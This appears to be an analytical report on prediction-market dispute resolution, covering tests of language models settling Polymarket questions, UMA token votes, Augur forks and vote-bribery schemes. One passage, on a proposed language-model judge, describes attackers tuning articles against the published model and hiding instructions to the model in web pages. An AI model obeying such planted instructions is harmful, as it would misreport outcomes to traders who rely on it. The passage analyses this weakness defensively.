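The best single model, DeepSeek, was right 82.4% of the time. A majority vote among the three models raised this to 82.9%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 83.4%. Always answering "No" would have been right 59% of the time.

If each model is right with probability p = 0.82 and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.91

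The actual vote fell well short of this because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Llama was wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong. One question asked whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. All three models found figures that implied a cut of about $825 billion, but they wrongly answered "No" because no page said that the bill had become law.

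In a second version of the test, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. Accuracy was only 76.1%, but most of the drop from the first test was there before the discussion began, perhaps because the two versions used different prompts. Without the changes made during the discussion, the three models would still have scored only 75% to 76% each, compared with 81% to 82% in the first test. Kota blames confident but mistaken models for talking the others out of correct answers, but only 88 of 3,567 answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two.

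Kota's most useful result is a rule for when to call in a person. When the models disagreed, the majority was right only 58% of the time. When they agreed and their average confidence was above the median, they were right 97.9% of the time. Those cases made up 47% of the questions, and Kota suggests sending the rest to people. The 97.9% figure may be somewhat inflated, since the confidence threshold came from the same questions.

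Even 97.9% accuracy would be too low for a reporter who had to post Polymarket's usual bond. If people challenged every mistake, the reporter would earn an average of $1.96 in rewards per report and lose about $16 in bonds. Accuracy also varied widely by subject. The models' weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. Kota also describes an earlier test by Chainlink Labs, in which a single model was right on 99.7% of Polymarket's sports questions and about 84% of its political ones. That test covered only markets with more than $100,000 of trading, which tend to get more news coverage.

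### AI models on disputed questions

Disputed questions are a harder test. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, downloaded the records of 140,582 Polymarket questions in October 2025. People had disputed 558 of them, of which 259 had reached a final outcome. The researchers asked five models to search the web and decide each of the 259 under Polymarket's rules. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers used its majority answer.

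In a separate test, they asked four of the models to predict from a question's rules and dates alone whether anyone would dispute it. They gave the models twelve examples, then 549 disputed questions mixed with 549 undisputed ones, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Matched the final outcome | Same answer all three times | Correctly guessed whether there would be a dispute |
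|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% | 54.10% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% | 47.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% | 57.01% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% | 39.98% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% | Not tested |

The 89.58% measures agreement with UMA's process rather than accuracy. If the token holders ruled wrongly on a question, a model's correct answer counted as an error. On the Zelensky suit market, where reasonable people disagreed about the rules, a match shows only that the model and the voters chose the same answer.

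Some of the 259 outcomes may not have come from a vote, because the study included any settled question with at least one dispute, and on Polymarket an unchallenged second report can settle a question after the first dispute. The models may also have read later articles that gave the result. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing else prevented this. Wen and colleagues also don't report how often a program that always answered "No" would have matched the outcomes.

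Wen and colleagues conclude from the guessing test that unclear wording is not a decisive cause of disputes, and that events after the question opens matter more. The test is too weak to show this, since the models may have been poor at spotting bad wording. GPT-4o did much worse than chance, flagging 254 undisputed questions and only 144 disputed ones. But the conclusion fits the UMA votes that Liu and colleagues counted, more than half of which ended in "too early". Reading a question's rules carefully would not reveal that somebody was going to report the answer a week too soon. Wording could still have caused most of the expensive disputes, such as the one over the Iran deal.

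Newer models than those in these two studies are now available, and they would probably make fewer mistakes in reading rules and dates. They would still need the right evidence. In an example from Kota, the actor Glen Powell hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, but none of the ten pages that the search found mentioned it, so all three models answered "No". A better model might have searched again or declined to answer.

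Kota reports that UMA's own experimental bot, OOTruthBot, costs about half a cent per question and can decline to give an outcome by answering "too early". Kota gives its accuracy as roughly 90% in one place and 78% in another. The bot also compares its answers with Polymarket's live prices. This may catch careless errors, but it would be a poor safeguard in a real dispute, because prices then partly reflect how traders expect the oracle to rule.

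### Fixing the judge before trading starts

Andrew Hall's essay for a16z crypto, part of a firm that invests in crypto companies, goes further by proposing that a language model make the final decision on the outcome. Whoever opened a market would choose an exact version of a model, write its instructions, list the sources it could consult, and record all of this on the blockchain before trading began, so that anyone who disliked the arrangement could stay out. After the event, the model's answer would determine who got paid.

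Hall argues that such a judge would own no tokens, take no bribes and apply rules that nobody could change halfway through. It would make mistakes, but he thinks traders could account for predictable ones in their prices. This is in tension with his own complaint that bad resolution makes prices hard to read. If traders knew that a model interpreted "suit" narrowly, the price of "Yes" would again depend on that interpretation as well as on what Zelensky wore.

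Hall accepts that someone could plant a false story in one of the listed sources. He expects this to be expensive with major outlets and feasible with small ones. Publishing the model and its instructions makes the attack easier, though, because an attacker can run draft articles through the same model until one produces the answer they want, then publish that one. They can also hide instructions to the model in a web page. Adding more models would help less if they all made the same mistakes, as Kota's three often did.

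Somebody also has to run the model and report its answer. If it runs on a company's servers, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company used the promised version. A web proof could show that the answer came from the company's server, but not which model produced it. Even if nobody cheats, two runs may give different answers. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 64% of the disputed questions, so the rules would have to specify how many runs count and what happens if their answers differ.

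The model may also disappear before the market ends. AI companies regularly withdraw old models, and a commitment on a blockchain cannot make them keep one running. A market that opened in 2025 on the 2028 presidential election could easily outlast the model. A model that anyone can download would avoid this. The market's creator could publish a hash of the model's files, and anybody with a copy and a powerful enough computer could run it. By 2028, however, attackers would have had three years to study its weaknesses. The rules for a long market should therefore name a replacement, which could be a newer model or a panel of people, and the date it takes over.

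## Settling disputed outcomes by token vote

When Ruth challenged Omar's early report, the dispute went to a vote of UMA token holders. They may live anywhere, vote under invented names and know nothing about Brookfield. Their main reason to look at the clerk's certificate is that they earn money by voting with the majority.

### Paying voters to agree

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if neither could contact the other. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. No place or time was correct in itself, so people chose what they expected the other person to choose. People now call such an answer a Schelling point.

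In 2014, Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's main inventor, proposed a scheme for reporting prices called SchellingCoin. Everyone submits a hash of the current price of ether in dollars and then reveals the price. A program sorts the answers and pays the people in the middle half. Nobody knows what the others have submitted, but they can all look at the same exchanges, so the real price is the easiest number to agree on. Sztorc's Truthcoin, from the same year, applied the idea to events. Its token holders would answer a batch of questions, and the software would move tokens from people whose ballots didn't fit the general pattern to people whose ballots did.

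Suppose a voter gains G tokens for siding with the majority and loses L tokens otherwise, and thinks the majority will say "Yes" with probability q. The average result of each vote is

"Yes": qG − (1 − q)L

"No": (1 − q)G − qL

The first minus the second is (2q − 1)(G + L), which is positive whenever q is above one half. The formula doesn't include whether Hale won, so that matters only if it affects what the voter expects others to say.

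The payment can reward a shared error. Suppose the certificate shows that Hale lost, but a national newspaper has mistakenly reported a win. Ruth, who is voting in another market's dispute, has read the certificate but thinks there is a 70% chance that most voters will follow the newspaper. If G and L are both 10 tokens, voting "Yes" earns her 4 tokens on average, and voting "No" loses her 4. If other voters reason the same way, "Yes" could win by a large margin even though most of them know it is false.

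The truth still has an advantage, because voters can each find it without talking to each other. The advantage is large for a football score and small for whether a jacket counts as a suit. It shrinks further if voters share another cue, such as an earlier ruling, a prominent member's opinion or an announced bribe.

### Augur's growing bonds and forks

Augur is a prediction market modelled on Truthcoin. Holders of its token, REP, stake it on the outcomes they believe to be true. *Augur* (2015), a white paper that the developers later revised for the platform's second version, describes how a dispute grows.

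Suppose an Augur market asks whether Hale won. The person who created the market has named a reporter, who has 24 hours after the event to answer. The reporter wrongly says "Yes", with 100 REP at stake. Anyone can dispute this by staking REP on "No", and many people can pool their tokens to do so. Together they need a bond of

B = 2A − 3S

where A is the total staked on all answers so far and S is the amount already staked on the answer they support. Here A is 100 and S is 0, so the bond is 200 REP. To change the answer back to "Yes", somebody would have to add 2 × 300 − 3 × 100 = 300 REP. The next bond for "No" would be 600, then 1,200 for "Yes", and so on.

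After each successful dispute, the new answer has twice as many tokens staked on it as all its rivals combined. If it stands, its backers can earn up to 50% of their stake from the losers' tokens. The return is the same in every round, so people who know the true answer should still find it worthwhile to back it as the bonds grow. If a group fails to raise a full bond, its members get their tokens back.

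Once a bond reaches 0.02% of all REP, the next dispute has to wait for a new weekly window, which gives honest holders time to raise money. Augur forks when the bond reaches 2.5% of all REP, which takes about seven more doublings, or about seven weeks.

In a fork, REP splits into one version for each possible answer, here "Yes", "No" and "Invalid". Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one version. The disputed market pays out according to the version that attracts the most tokens. The white paper argues that nobody will trade on a platform that records false results, so tokens in the false versions will earn no fees and become worthless. Here, a holder who chose "Yes" would own tokens in a version that falsely records Hale as the winner, and that version would have trouble attracting customers.

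This resembles the choice Ethereum's users faced after The DAO, except that the traders' money on Augur is in a separate dollar token, DAI, which a fork of REP cannot duplicate. The fork therefore protects honest REP holders better than it protects traders. If most REP moved to the false version, traders who had bet correctly on Hale would lose their money, while honest REP holders would keep a token that might still have value.

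A fork also stops disputes in all other unfinished markets until it ends. The white paper describes forking as a last resort that should be rare. Ideally, the threat of a fork is enough to prevent one, since nobody should pay for a series of growing bonds if they expect to end up with worthless tokens. But this assumes that holders can tell which answer is true. In a dispute like the one over Zelensky's suit, honest holders could choose different versions, and Augur might split in two.

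### UMA's hidden vote

UMA does not fork when holders disagree about an outcome. Voters in the minority lose a few tokens but still hold the same token as the majority. According to UMA's *FAQs*, holders must stake their tokens to vote, and their weight is the amount they stake. For the first 24 hours they submit hashes of their votes, much as Ruth did with her forecast, and for the next 24 they reveal the votes.

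An answer wins if holders vote with at least 5 million tokens in total and at least 65% of all staked tokens back that answer. Abstentions therefore count against every answer. If holders have staked 20 million tokens and vote with 15 million of them, 12 million for "No" and 3 million for "Yes", then "No" has 80% of the votes but only 60% of the stake, so it fails and the vote "rolls" into another round. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the 2023 version of the voting system, adds that a question can be deleted after four rolls, mainly to let voters remove spam. It also describes an emergency procedure that can bypass the vote if the system breaks.

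Staked tokens earn about 17% a year in newly issued tokens, however their owner votes. Each wrong or missed vote costs 0.1% of the stake, and the people who voted with the winning side share these penalties. A holder with 10,000 staked tokens would lose 10 for a wrong vote. If the holders of 80% of all staked tokens voted correctly, the same holder would gain 2.5 tokens for a correct vote.

UMA's developers set the penalty so that someone who missed every vote would lose roughly what they earned from staking. Disputes have since become much more common. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by 18 May, or about eight a day, which is more than in all of 2025. If each led to one vote, a holder who missed them all would have lost about two-thirds of their stake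 in under five months.

The penalty therefore gives people a strong reason to vote on everything, but few can research eight questions a day. UMA gives voters a language model's summary of the public discussion of each dispute and tells them to check the arguments themselves. It also warns in its guide that some commenters may be trying to influence the vote for profit.

The guide also suggests that voters check a market's odds and do more research before voting against strong ones, though they shouldn't simply follow the odds. This is a reasonable way to catch careless mistakes. In a disputed market, however, traders are also trying to guess the vote, so voters and traders may be relying on each other's guesses. A trader who pushed up the price of "Yes" before a vote might also persuade a few hurried voters.

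Hiding the votes doesn't prevent this. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* explains that the hashes stop voters from seeing how others have voted, so that each decides independently. But voters can still read the same discussion, and a large holder can announce a position before anyone votes. The formula for a voter's earnings depends on expectations, which people can form without seeing any ballots.

### Dispute rates and vote results

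Published figures for how often people dispute Polymarket outcomes range from 0.2% of contracts to the 1.5% of reports that Kota gives. Both can be right, because one counts contracts and the other counts reports. Suppose a platform has 1,000 contracts, most of which are still open or settle from a price feed, and people have made 200 reports on the others. If people challenged three of those reports, two of them on the same contract, they disputed 1.5% of the reports but only 0.2% of the contracts.

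The share of contracts that are disputed also depends on the mix of contracts. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin series alone adds 288 contracts a day that nobody can dispute, so the share could fall even as disputes on political questions become more common. In the Polymarket records that Wen and colleagues downloaded in October 2025, before that series began, 0.4% of questions were disputed.

For the disputes that reach a vote, the 3,323 decisions that Liu and colleagues collected divide as follows:

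| Decision | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.93% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.77% |
| No | 640 | 19.26% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.05% |

Voters can decide that a report came "too early" even if its answer later proves correct, as when someone reports the winner of the Super Bowl five minutes before the end. Most such cases are easy to judge from the time of the report. The other 1,531 votes, about 46% of the total, were on what had happened, and they include the expensive arguments over wording.

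The table shows what voters decided. Liu and colleagues did not assess whether those decisions were correct, so the "Yes" and "No" rows include any false answers that won a vote. Their paper opens with an example.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

In early 2025, the United States was negotiating for access to Ukraine's minerals, and Polymarket users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal before April. The two governments had planned to sign one on 28 February, but Trump and Zelensky argued on camera at the White House and the signing was cancelled. Talks continued in March.

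In the last week of March, when no agreement had yet met the rules, somebody reported "Yes". Somebody else challenged the report, so it went to a vote of UMA's token holders. They could have chosen "Too early", which would have been correct because the deadline was still a few days away. They chose "Yes", and the contract paid the people who had bought it. The two countries signed a minerals deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

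CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* identified one voter, BornTooLate.eth, who had accumulated more than 1.3 million UMA. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that this holder was among the five largest stakers and had voted "Yes", and that UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack. By contrast, Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* states that a large holder swung the result.

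The result was wrong, but it is less clear that one person caused it. At the time, an answer needed only a simple majority. According to UMA's documentation, an average vote before the 2023 upgrade involved 18 to 20 million tokens. If turnout in March 2025 was similar, 1.3 million tokens were about 7% of the vote. Unless BornTooLate.eth controlled other wallets, holders with several times as many tokens must also have voted "Yes". CoinDesk also found that nobody seemed to have made much money, which would be odd for a planned theft.

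A shared error is at least as plausible. Some voters may have thought that Ukraine's general willingness to sign was enough for a "Yes". Others may have expected "Yes" to win and voted for it to avoid the penalty. Traders who held "No" lost money either way.

Polymarket told its users on Discord that the market had been resolved too soon, because nobody had confirmed a deal. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that it promised clearer rules but said this was not a "market failure" that would justify refunds. The company therefore let the outcome stand after admitting it was wrong. It would probably have had to pay refunds from its own funds, since the holders of "Yes" were entitled to the money deposited in the contract.

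About two weeks later, on 10 April, a proposal to raise the voting threshold to 65% appeared on UMA's forum. The change was in place by 8 May, and UMA said in its announcement that the old rule had sometimes let a divided vote settle a dispute. On the same day, UMA announced that its voting application would show Polymarket's clarifications so that all voters had the same information.

The higher threshold would have stopped the Ukraine result only if "Yes" had received less than 65%. It also lets holders of just over 35% of the stake block any answer, where they previously needed half. In July 2025, a forum user accused voters in the Zelensky suit dispute of coordinating "bad-faith" votes for "too early" after the deadline had passed. If so, they were using an option meant for premature reports to delay a decision.

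### Voters who hold bets

In May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* compared the wallets that vote on UMA with the wallets that trade on Polymarket. According to Chepkova, it linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

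Having a Polymarket account isn't a conflict of interest in itself, and the one-in-five figure doesn't show how large the bets were or whether they changed any result. But a voter can hide a bet by placing it from a separate wallet, so the true figure is probably higher. The analysis was possible only because the votes and many of the trades are on public ledgers, and an outsider could not do the same for a company's internal committee.

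A small voter's best choice is to vote with the expected majority, even if they have bet on the outcome. Someone with 10,000 staked tokens and a $1,000 bet stands to gain or lose far more from the bet than from a 10-token penalty, but is very unlikely to decide the vote. But if the owners of three or four of the ten largest wallets have bet on "Yes", they may be able to decide the outcome, which gives other voters who notice this a reason to vote the same way.

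One prominent voter, known as "Scout", admitted to the newspaper that he regularly voted on markets where he had bets. He defended this by saying the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". UMA.rocks, a group he belonged to, removed him over allegations of market manipulation.

Scout has a point about expertise, since traders have often read a question's rules closely and followed the news for weeks. But they could share that knowledge in the public discussion without voting. A rule against voting on one's own bets would be hard to enforce, because anyone can open another wallet, but it would at least stop people from doing so openly.

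Nic Carter, an investor in crypto companies, told the *Journal* that Polymarket should settle disputes itself instead of leaving them to anonymous token holders. Chepkova suggests that Polymarket, which adopted UMA in 2022, has left disputes to outsiders because doing so supported its legal argument that the platform was decentralised, offshore and beyond the reach of American regulators. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, called the process "messy" and said improvements were coming.

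The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* says that Polymarket plans to issue its own token, POLY, which might replace UMA's in disputes, though the company has given no date. A different token wouldn't remove the conflict of interest unless something stopped its holders from betting.

### The lawsuit over Strategy's bitcoins

The dispute over Strategy's sale of 32 bitcoins has gone to an ordinary court. UMA's vote ended in "No" on 3 June 2026. On 3 July, two holders of "Yes" shares, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued in the Supreme Court of the State of New York, which is a trial court. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* lists the defendants as the two companies behind Polymarket, chief executive Coplan, and marketing chief Matthew Modabber.

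The plaintiffs argue that Polymarket broke its contract when its bulletin added a condition that somebody had to confirm the sale by the deadline. They also accuse the company of deceptive advertising, because it promises outcomes based on rules fixed in advance. According to the complaint quoted in The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), a prediction market that ignores a proven event "does not seek truth; it controls payout". The plaintiffs want $1 for each "Yes" share, further damages and an injunction.

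The vote is poor evidence that the bulletin was a fair reading of the rules, although Polymarket will probably reply that traders accepted UMA's procedure when they bought their shares. UMA's application shows such bulletins to every voter, and every voter knows that the others have seen them. A voter who thought the bulletin contradicted the original rules would still have expected most others to follow it, and would have lost tokens by voting "Yes". Polymarket can therefore create a Schelling point by publishing a single sentence, even though others make the formal decision.

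A court that disagreed with the vote could order Polymarket to pay the plaintiffs from its own funds without changing the "No" recorded on the blockchain. Polymarket had not responded publicly when The Defiant reported the suit in July, and there has been no clear public sign of a ruling or settlement since.

### Appeals against a majority

Suing is slow and expensive, so a trader who lost $200 is unlikely to try it. Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper appeal. They object that UMA and Augur rely on a fall in the token's price to punish false votes. That loss is unrelated to the attackers' gain, and none of it goes to the cheated traders.

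In this design, token holders still vote on disputes, but anyone who thinks the result is wrong can post a bond and ask a second, trusted group to review it. If the reviewers find that the majority voted for a false answer, those voters lose their stake, which goes to compensate the traders. Most disputes would never reach the reviewers, just as most court judgments are never appealed.

The design also pays voters more for harder questions. UMA's penalty is 0.1% of the stake whether the vote concerns a football score or the meaning of a memorandum with Iran, so voters have little reason to spend longer on the memorandum. Liu and colleagues would announce a separate reward for each dispute and let token holders decide whether to commit tokens to that dispute. In a simulation based on Polymarket and UMA records, a reward of about $120 or less was enough for 99% of the markets that the system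 accepted. The figure was about $20 if checking the facts was cheap and under $500 if it was expensive.

The simulation doesn't test how to choose the reviewers, which is the hardest part. If Polymarket appointed them, traders would again depend on Polymarket, though only in appealed disputes. Reality.eth, an older oracle from Edmund Edgar, allows a different arbitrator for each question, so people can see before they bet who would make the final decision. Kleros, an arbitration service on Ethereum, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and each appeal goes to a larger jury. Kleros pays jurors who agree with the majority, so an appeal is also a Schelling vote, with more voters. A larger jury is less likely to be skewed by chance or corruption, but it wouldn't correct an error that most jurors shared.

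Another approach lets users overrule the voters. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* mentions that Polymarket and UMA were exploring a new oracle with EigenLayer, a staking project on Ethereum. EigenLayer designed its EIGEN token so that someone who believes a majority of stakers lied can put up a bond and create a new version of the token without the accused stakers' deposits. Exchanges and users then decide which version to accept. Because the choice isn't left to token holders alone, as it is in Augur's fork, a dishonest majority can lose even if it stays united.

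For that to work, the truth must be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. The score of a World Cup final is common knowledge. The result of a local election might not be, because an exchange in Singapore has no reason to follow a recount in Brookfield, and most users would probably keep whichever version they already had. A fork over a $100 bet would also cost far more than the bet, so small markets would need another form of appeal.

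None of these designs can punish voters fairly when a question has no single right answer. Liu and colleagues exclude such questions, giving the Strategy sale and Zelensky's suit as examples. If the rules don't say whether a sale has to be public by the deadline, taking tokens from one side would punish people for how they read an unclear sentence. Unlike a token vote, a human panel could still publish its reasons, so that the next person to write a question about Strategy would know which words to add.

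## Estimating what it would cost to buy a false outcome

Token holders can record a false outcome by mistake, or because somebody bribed them or bought enough tokens to outvote everyone else. UMA's developers accept in their documentation that anyone can corrupt an oracle on a blockchain "for a price", so they try to keep the cost of corruption above the profit from it. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) points out that the same condition applies to a company that settles its own markets, because its staff could also be tempted if a false answer paid them more than it cost them.

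### How much stake a vote needs

Suppose the Brookfield clerk has certified Hale's defeat, and "Yes" shares in a market on whether he would win have dropped to $0.02. An attacker who buys a million of them for $20,000 and then gets "Yes" recorded collects $1 million. Nobody can take more out of the market than its open interest, the total money that depends on how the question resolves, so open interest is a cautious estimate of the profit an attacker could make inside that market.

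For the cost, suppose token holders have committed stake worth W dollars to a vote, and an answer needs a share α of that stake to win. Suppose also that somebody will confiscate the stake of everyone who votes for a false answer. Attackers need at least αW to win, so they lose at least αW. If the false outcome is worth π to them, the attack does not pay as long as

αW ≥ π

Dividing both sides by α gives the smallest safe stake, which Liu and colleagues call r:

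r = π/α

UMA's threshold is 65%, so α is 0.65. If $3.25 million depends on a question, the vote needs 3.25/0.65 = $5 million of stake. Attackers would have to put up $3.25 million to win $3.25 million. If holders had committed only $4 million, the attackers would need $2.6 million and would profit by $650,000. Under a simple majority rule, the same vote would need $6.5 million of stake.

More stake is needed when the same tokens back several votes. Suppose two markets with $3.25 million each go to a vote on the same day, and the same $5 million of stake backs both. Each market passes the test on its own. But attackers with $3.25 million of stake could falsify both outcomes and gain $6.5 million, and they can lose their stake only once. Together, the two markets need $10 million of stake to pass. Polymarket has about eight disputes a day, so UMA's voters often have to decide several markets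 at once.

### What the attackers would actually lose

The formula depends on confiscation, but UMA does not confiscate anything from a majority. Its 0.1% penalty falls on whoever loses the vote, so if attackers win, the honest voters pay them. The attackers lose money only if people stop trusting the oracle and the token's price falls. If they hold $3.25 million of tokens and the price drops by 20%, they lose $650,000, so they would profit from attacking any market that pays them more than that.

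Buying millions of dollars' worth of tokens would raise the price and attract attention, but existing holders don't need to buy any. Rahman and colleagues found that the top five UMA wallets control 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 control more than 65%, which is enough to decide any dispute. The best reason to expect these holders not to attack is that they would lose the most if the price collapsed, but this reason weakens as the token loses value. Rahman and colleagues warn of a spiral in which each successful attack lowers the price and makes the next attack cheaper.

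Attackers can avoid even this loss by borrowing the tokens. They owe the lender a fixed number of tokens rather than a dollar amount, so the lender bears any fall in the price. Confiscating the tokens would make the attack more expensive, but by less than the formula suggests, because the attackers could buy replacements after the price falls. If they borrowed $3.25 million of tokens, forfeited them all for voting for a false answer, and the price fell by 80%, the replacements would cost $650,000. Finding holders willing to lend that many tokens may be hard, though, when so few wallets own most of them.

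Attackers can also bet against the token by selling borrowed tokens before the vote and buying them back afterwards at a lower price. The fall in price meant to punish them then adds to their profit. If voters also had to deposit dollar tokens, that part of their stake would keep its value during an attack.

A program cannot confiscate liars' tokens unless someone outside the vote identifies which side lied. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) compares two cases. In the first, the truth is B, 80% of voters honestly report B, and the other 20% are attackers or have taken a bribe. In the second, the truth is A, but 80% are attackers or have taken a bribe to report B. The program receives the same votes in both cases, so if it takes tokens from the minority, it punishes liars in the first and honest voters in the second.

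### Bets elsewhere that copy the outcome

Augur's developers tried to calculate how valuable their token, REP, would have to be to keep the platform safe. An attacker who won a fork could falsify every unfinished market, so their white paper, *Augur*, adds up the open interest of the whole platform, Iₐ. It then adds Iₚ, the money in "parasitic" markets, which pay out according to Augur's recorded outcomes but pay no fees to Augur. Ruth and Omar could create one by signing a private $1 million contract that pays out according to the outcome Augur records about Hale. REP holders would earn nothing from the contract, but Ruth would stand to gain another $1 million from a false "Yes".

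Suppose a share S of all M tokens moves to the true version in a fork. The attackers must move at least as many to a false version. If a token is worth P before the fork and P_f in the false version, this costs them (P − P_f)SM. The attack does not pay if

Iₐ + Iₚ < (P − P_f)SM

It is impossible if S is more than half, because there are not enough tokens left for the attackers to use. If tokens in the false version are worthless, P_f is zero, and the condition becomes

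PM > (Iₐ + Iₚ)/S

The market value of all REP tokens must exceed the total amount at risk divided by the share of those tokens that moves to the true version.

The original white paper assumed that at least 20% of tokens would move to the true version and that outside bets would be at most half as large as Augur's own, so REP had to be worth 1.5/0.2 = 7.5 times the open interest. The revised version of *Augur* assumes 50%, because tokens that holders don't move within 60 days stay locked in the abandoned version. This lowers the multiple to 1.5/0.5 = 3, though the developers aimed for 5 to allow for sudden jumps in betting. With $10 million of open interest, REP would have to be worth $75 million under the first assumption and $30 million under the second. No one can know which assumption is more accurate until a fork happens.

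Augur can't measure the outside bets, so nobody can ever be certain the oracle is secure, according to the white paper. Augur's main remedy is to raise its fees when REP is worth too little, from a starting rate of 1% to as much as 33.3%. The fees go to REP holders, so higher fees should make the token more valuable. But they also give traders a reason to move to a copycat market that has no reporters to pay, which reduces Augur's income and increases the outside bets. The revised white paper mentions no significant outside betting at the time, but calls the problem unsolved and possibly unsolvable. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* conjectures that no public oracle can solve it, whether a company or token holders run it. That seems right, since nobody who publishes an outcome can stop strangers from betting on it.

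The same paper works out how much honest bettors must pay for security. Suppose a platform settles n questions a year, one after another, with I dollars bet on each, and gives token holders a fee of x on every dollar. The holders receive nxI a year. If investors want a yearly return of Y, they will value all the tokens together at nxI/Y. An attacker needs half of them, so the attack does not pay if

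nxI/(2Y) > I, or x > 2Y/n

A platform with one question a month and investors who want a 30% annual return must charge a fee above 5% to protect its customers against a bought outcome. With one question a week and a 25% annual return, a fee of just under 1% is enough. If outsiders also bet on the same outcomes, and their bets total half the amount bet on the platform, the monthly platform must charge its own customers 7.5% to protect both groups.

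UMA's original plan also relied on fees, using them to buy back UMA tokens whenever corrupting the oracle was worth more than the cost of a majority of the votes (OpenZeppelin, 2020). The buybacks would have made votes more expensive to buy, but they would have done little against someone who could get votes without buying tokens.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

The computer scientist Andrew Miller thought of a way to do this, which Vitalik Buterin explains in *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015). Suppose Hale lost, and each voter earns $10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber who wants "Yes" recorded sets up a smart contract that pays $11 to everyone who voted "Yes" if "Yes" loses, and nothing if "Yes" wins. Ruth's payoffs are as follows:

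| What most others vote | Ruth votes "No" (true) | Ruth votes "Yes" without the promise | Ruth votes "Yes" with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| "Yes" | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Without the promise, Ruth does better by lying only if she expects most others to lie. The promise makes voting "Yes" pay her more whatever the others do, even if she is sure the briber will fail. The same is true of every voter, and if they all choose the higher payment, "Yes" wins and the briber owes nothing. In the attack's name, P is the ordinary reward, here $10, and epsilon is the small extra, here $1.

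The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable, and risks losing it. With 100 voters, $1,100 in the contract is more than enough. If only 40 accept the offer, "Yes" loses and the briber pays $440 without changing the outcome.

If voters are also penalised for a wrong vote, the promised payment must exceed the reward and penalty combined. In the earlier UMA example, a holder with 10,000 staked tokens gained 2.5 for a correct vote and lost 10 for a wrong one, so a promise of 13 is enough. If holders have staked 20 million tokens, the briber needs to win over 13 million of them. This requires a fund of about 17,000 tokens, roughly 0.1% of that 13 million. UMA acknowledges in its documentation that a bribe of this kind could push the cost of corruption below the profit.

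This leaves out the fall in the token's price. If a false "Yes" lowered UMA's price by 5%, the same holder would lose the equivalent of 500 tokens, far more than the bribe. But a small holder can hardly affect the result and will suffer the loss whether or not they take the bribe, so the loss gives them little reason to refuse. An owner of 10% of the votes would have to take it into account. So although concentrated ownership makes it easier for a few wallets to conspire, it also makes their owners more expensive to bribe.

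Some voters would refuse on principle. Buterin notes that a similar promise to miners could in theory overturn a proof-of-work blockchain, yet such blockchains have survived, perhaps because attackers can't be sure that enough miners would accept. Traders on the other side could also make their own promise, a contest that *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* considers. If holders of "No" shares promised $11 to anyone who voted "No" and lost, each voter would do best by voting with the minority. The result would be hard to predict, but one of the two bribers would have to pay.

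UMA hides votes until everyone has voted, but this doesn't prevent the bribe, because the briber's contract can pay out once the votes are public. Permanently secret ballots would make it harder to check who had earned the bribe, though the oracle would then need another way to reward and penalise voters. Rahman and colleagues also favour randomly chosen panels, with larger ones on appeal. A publicly offered bribe would still reach whoever was on the panel, but the briber would need a larger fund for each appeal.

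Buterin also considers having each vote decide who deserved a reward in the previous one, so that a briber would have to corrupt every later vote as well. But if voters expected a briber to control some distant round by actually paying, they would have a reason to cooperate with the briber in all the rounds before it. In another defence he considers, voters agree that 51 of every 100 will vote truthfully while 49 take the bribe. This would record the truth at the briber's expense, but each of the 51 could earn an extra dollar by switching, and "Yes" would win if two of them did.

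Paul Sztorc's defence is to require large deposits from voters and take more of the minority's deposits the closer the vote is, up to the full amount when the vote is almost evenly split. With deposits of $1,000, the briber would have to promise each voter more than $1,000 instead of $11. The bribe would still cost nothing if it worked, but far fewer people could afford to promise it. However, honest voters could lose their entire deposits on unclear questions, which are the most likely to split them evenly.

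Buterin's defence in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* brings in people from outside the vote. After a vote, deposits stay frozen for an hour, during which anyone can raise an alarm by depositing 50 times the ordinary reward, or $500 in this example. If someone does, the oracle splits into two versions, one for each answer, and users choose between them. In the version with the true answer, the person who raised the alarm makes a $500 profit, honest voters get $50 each and liars lose $100 each.

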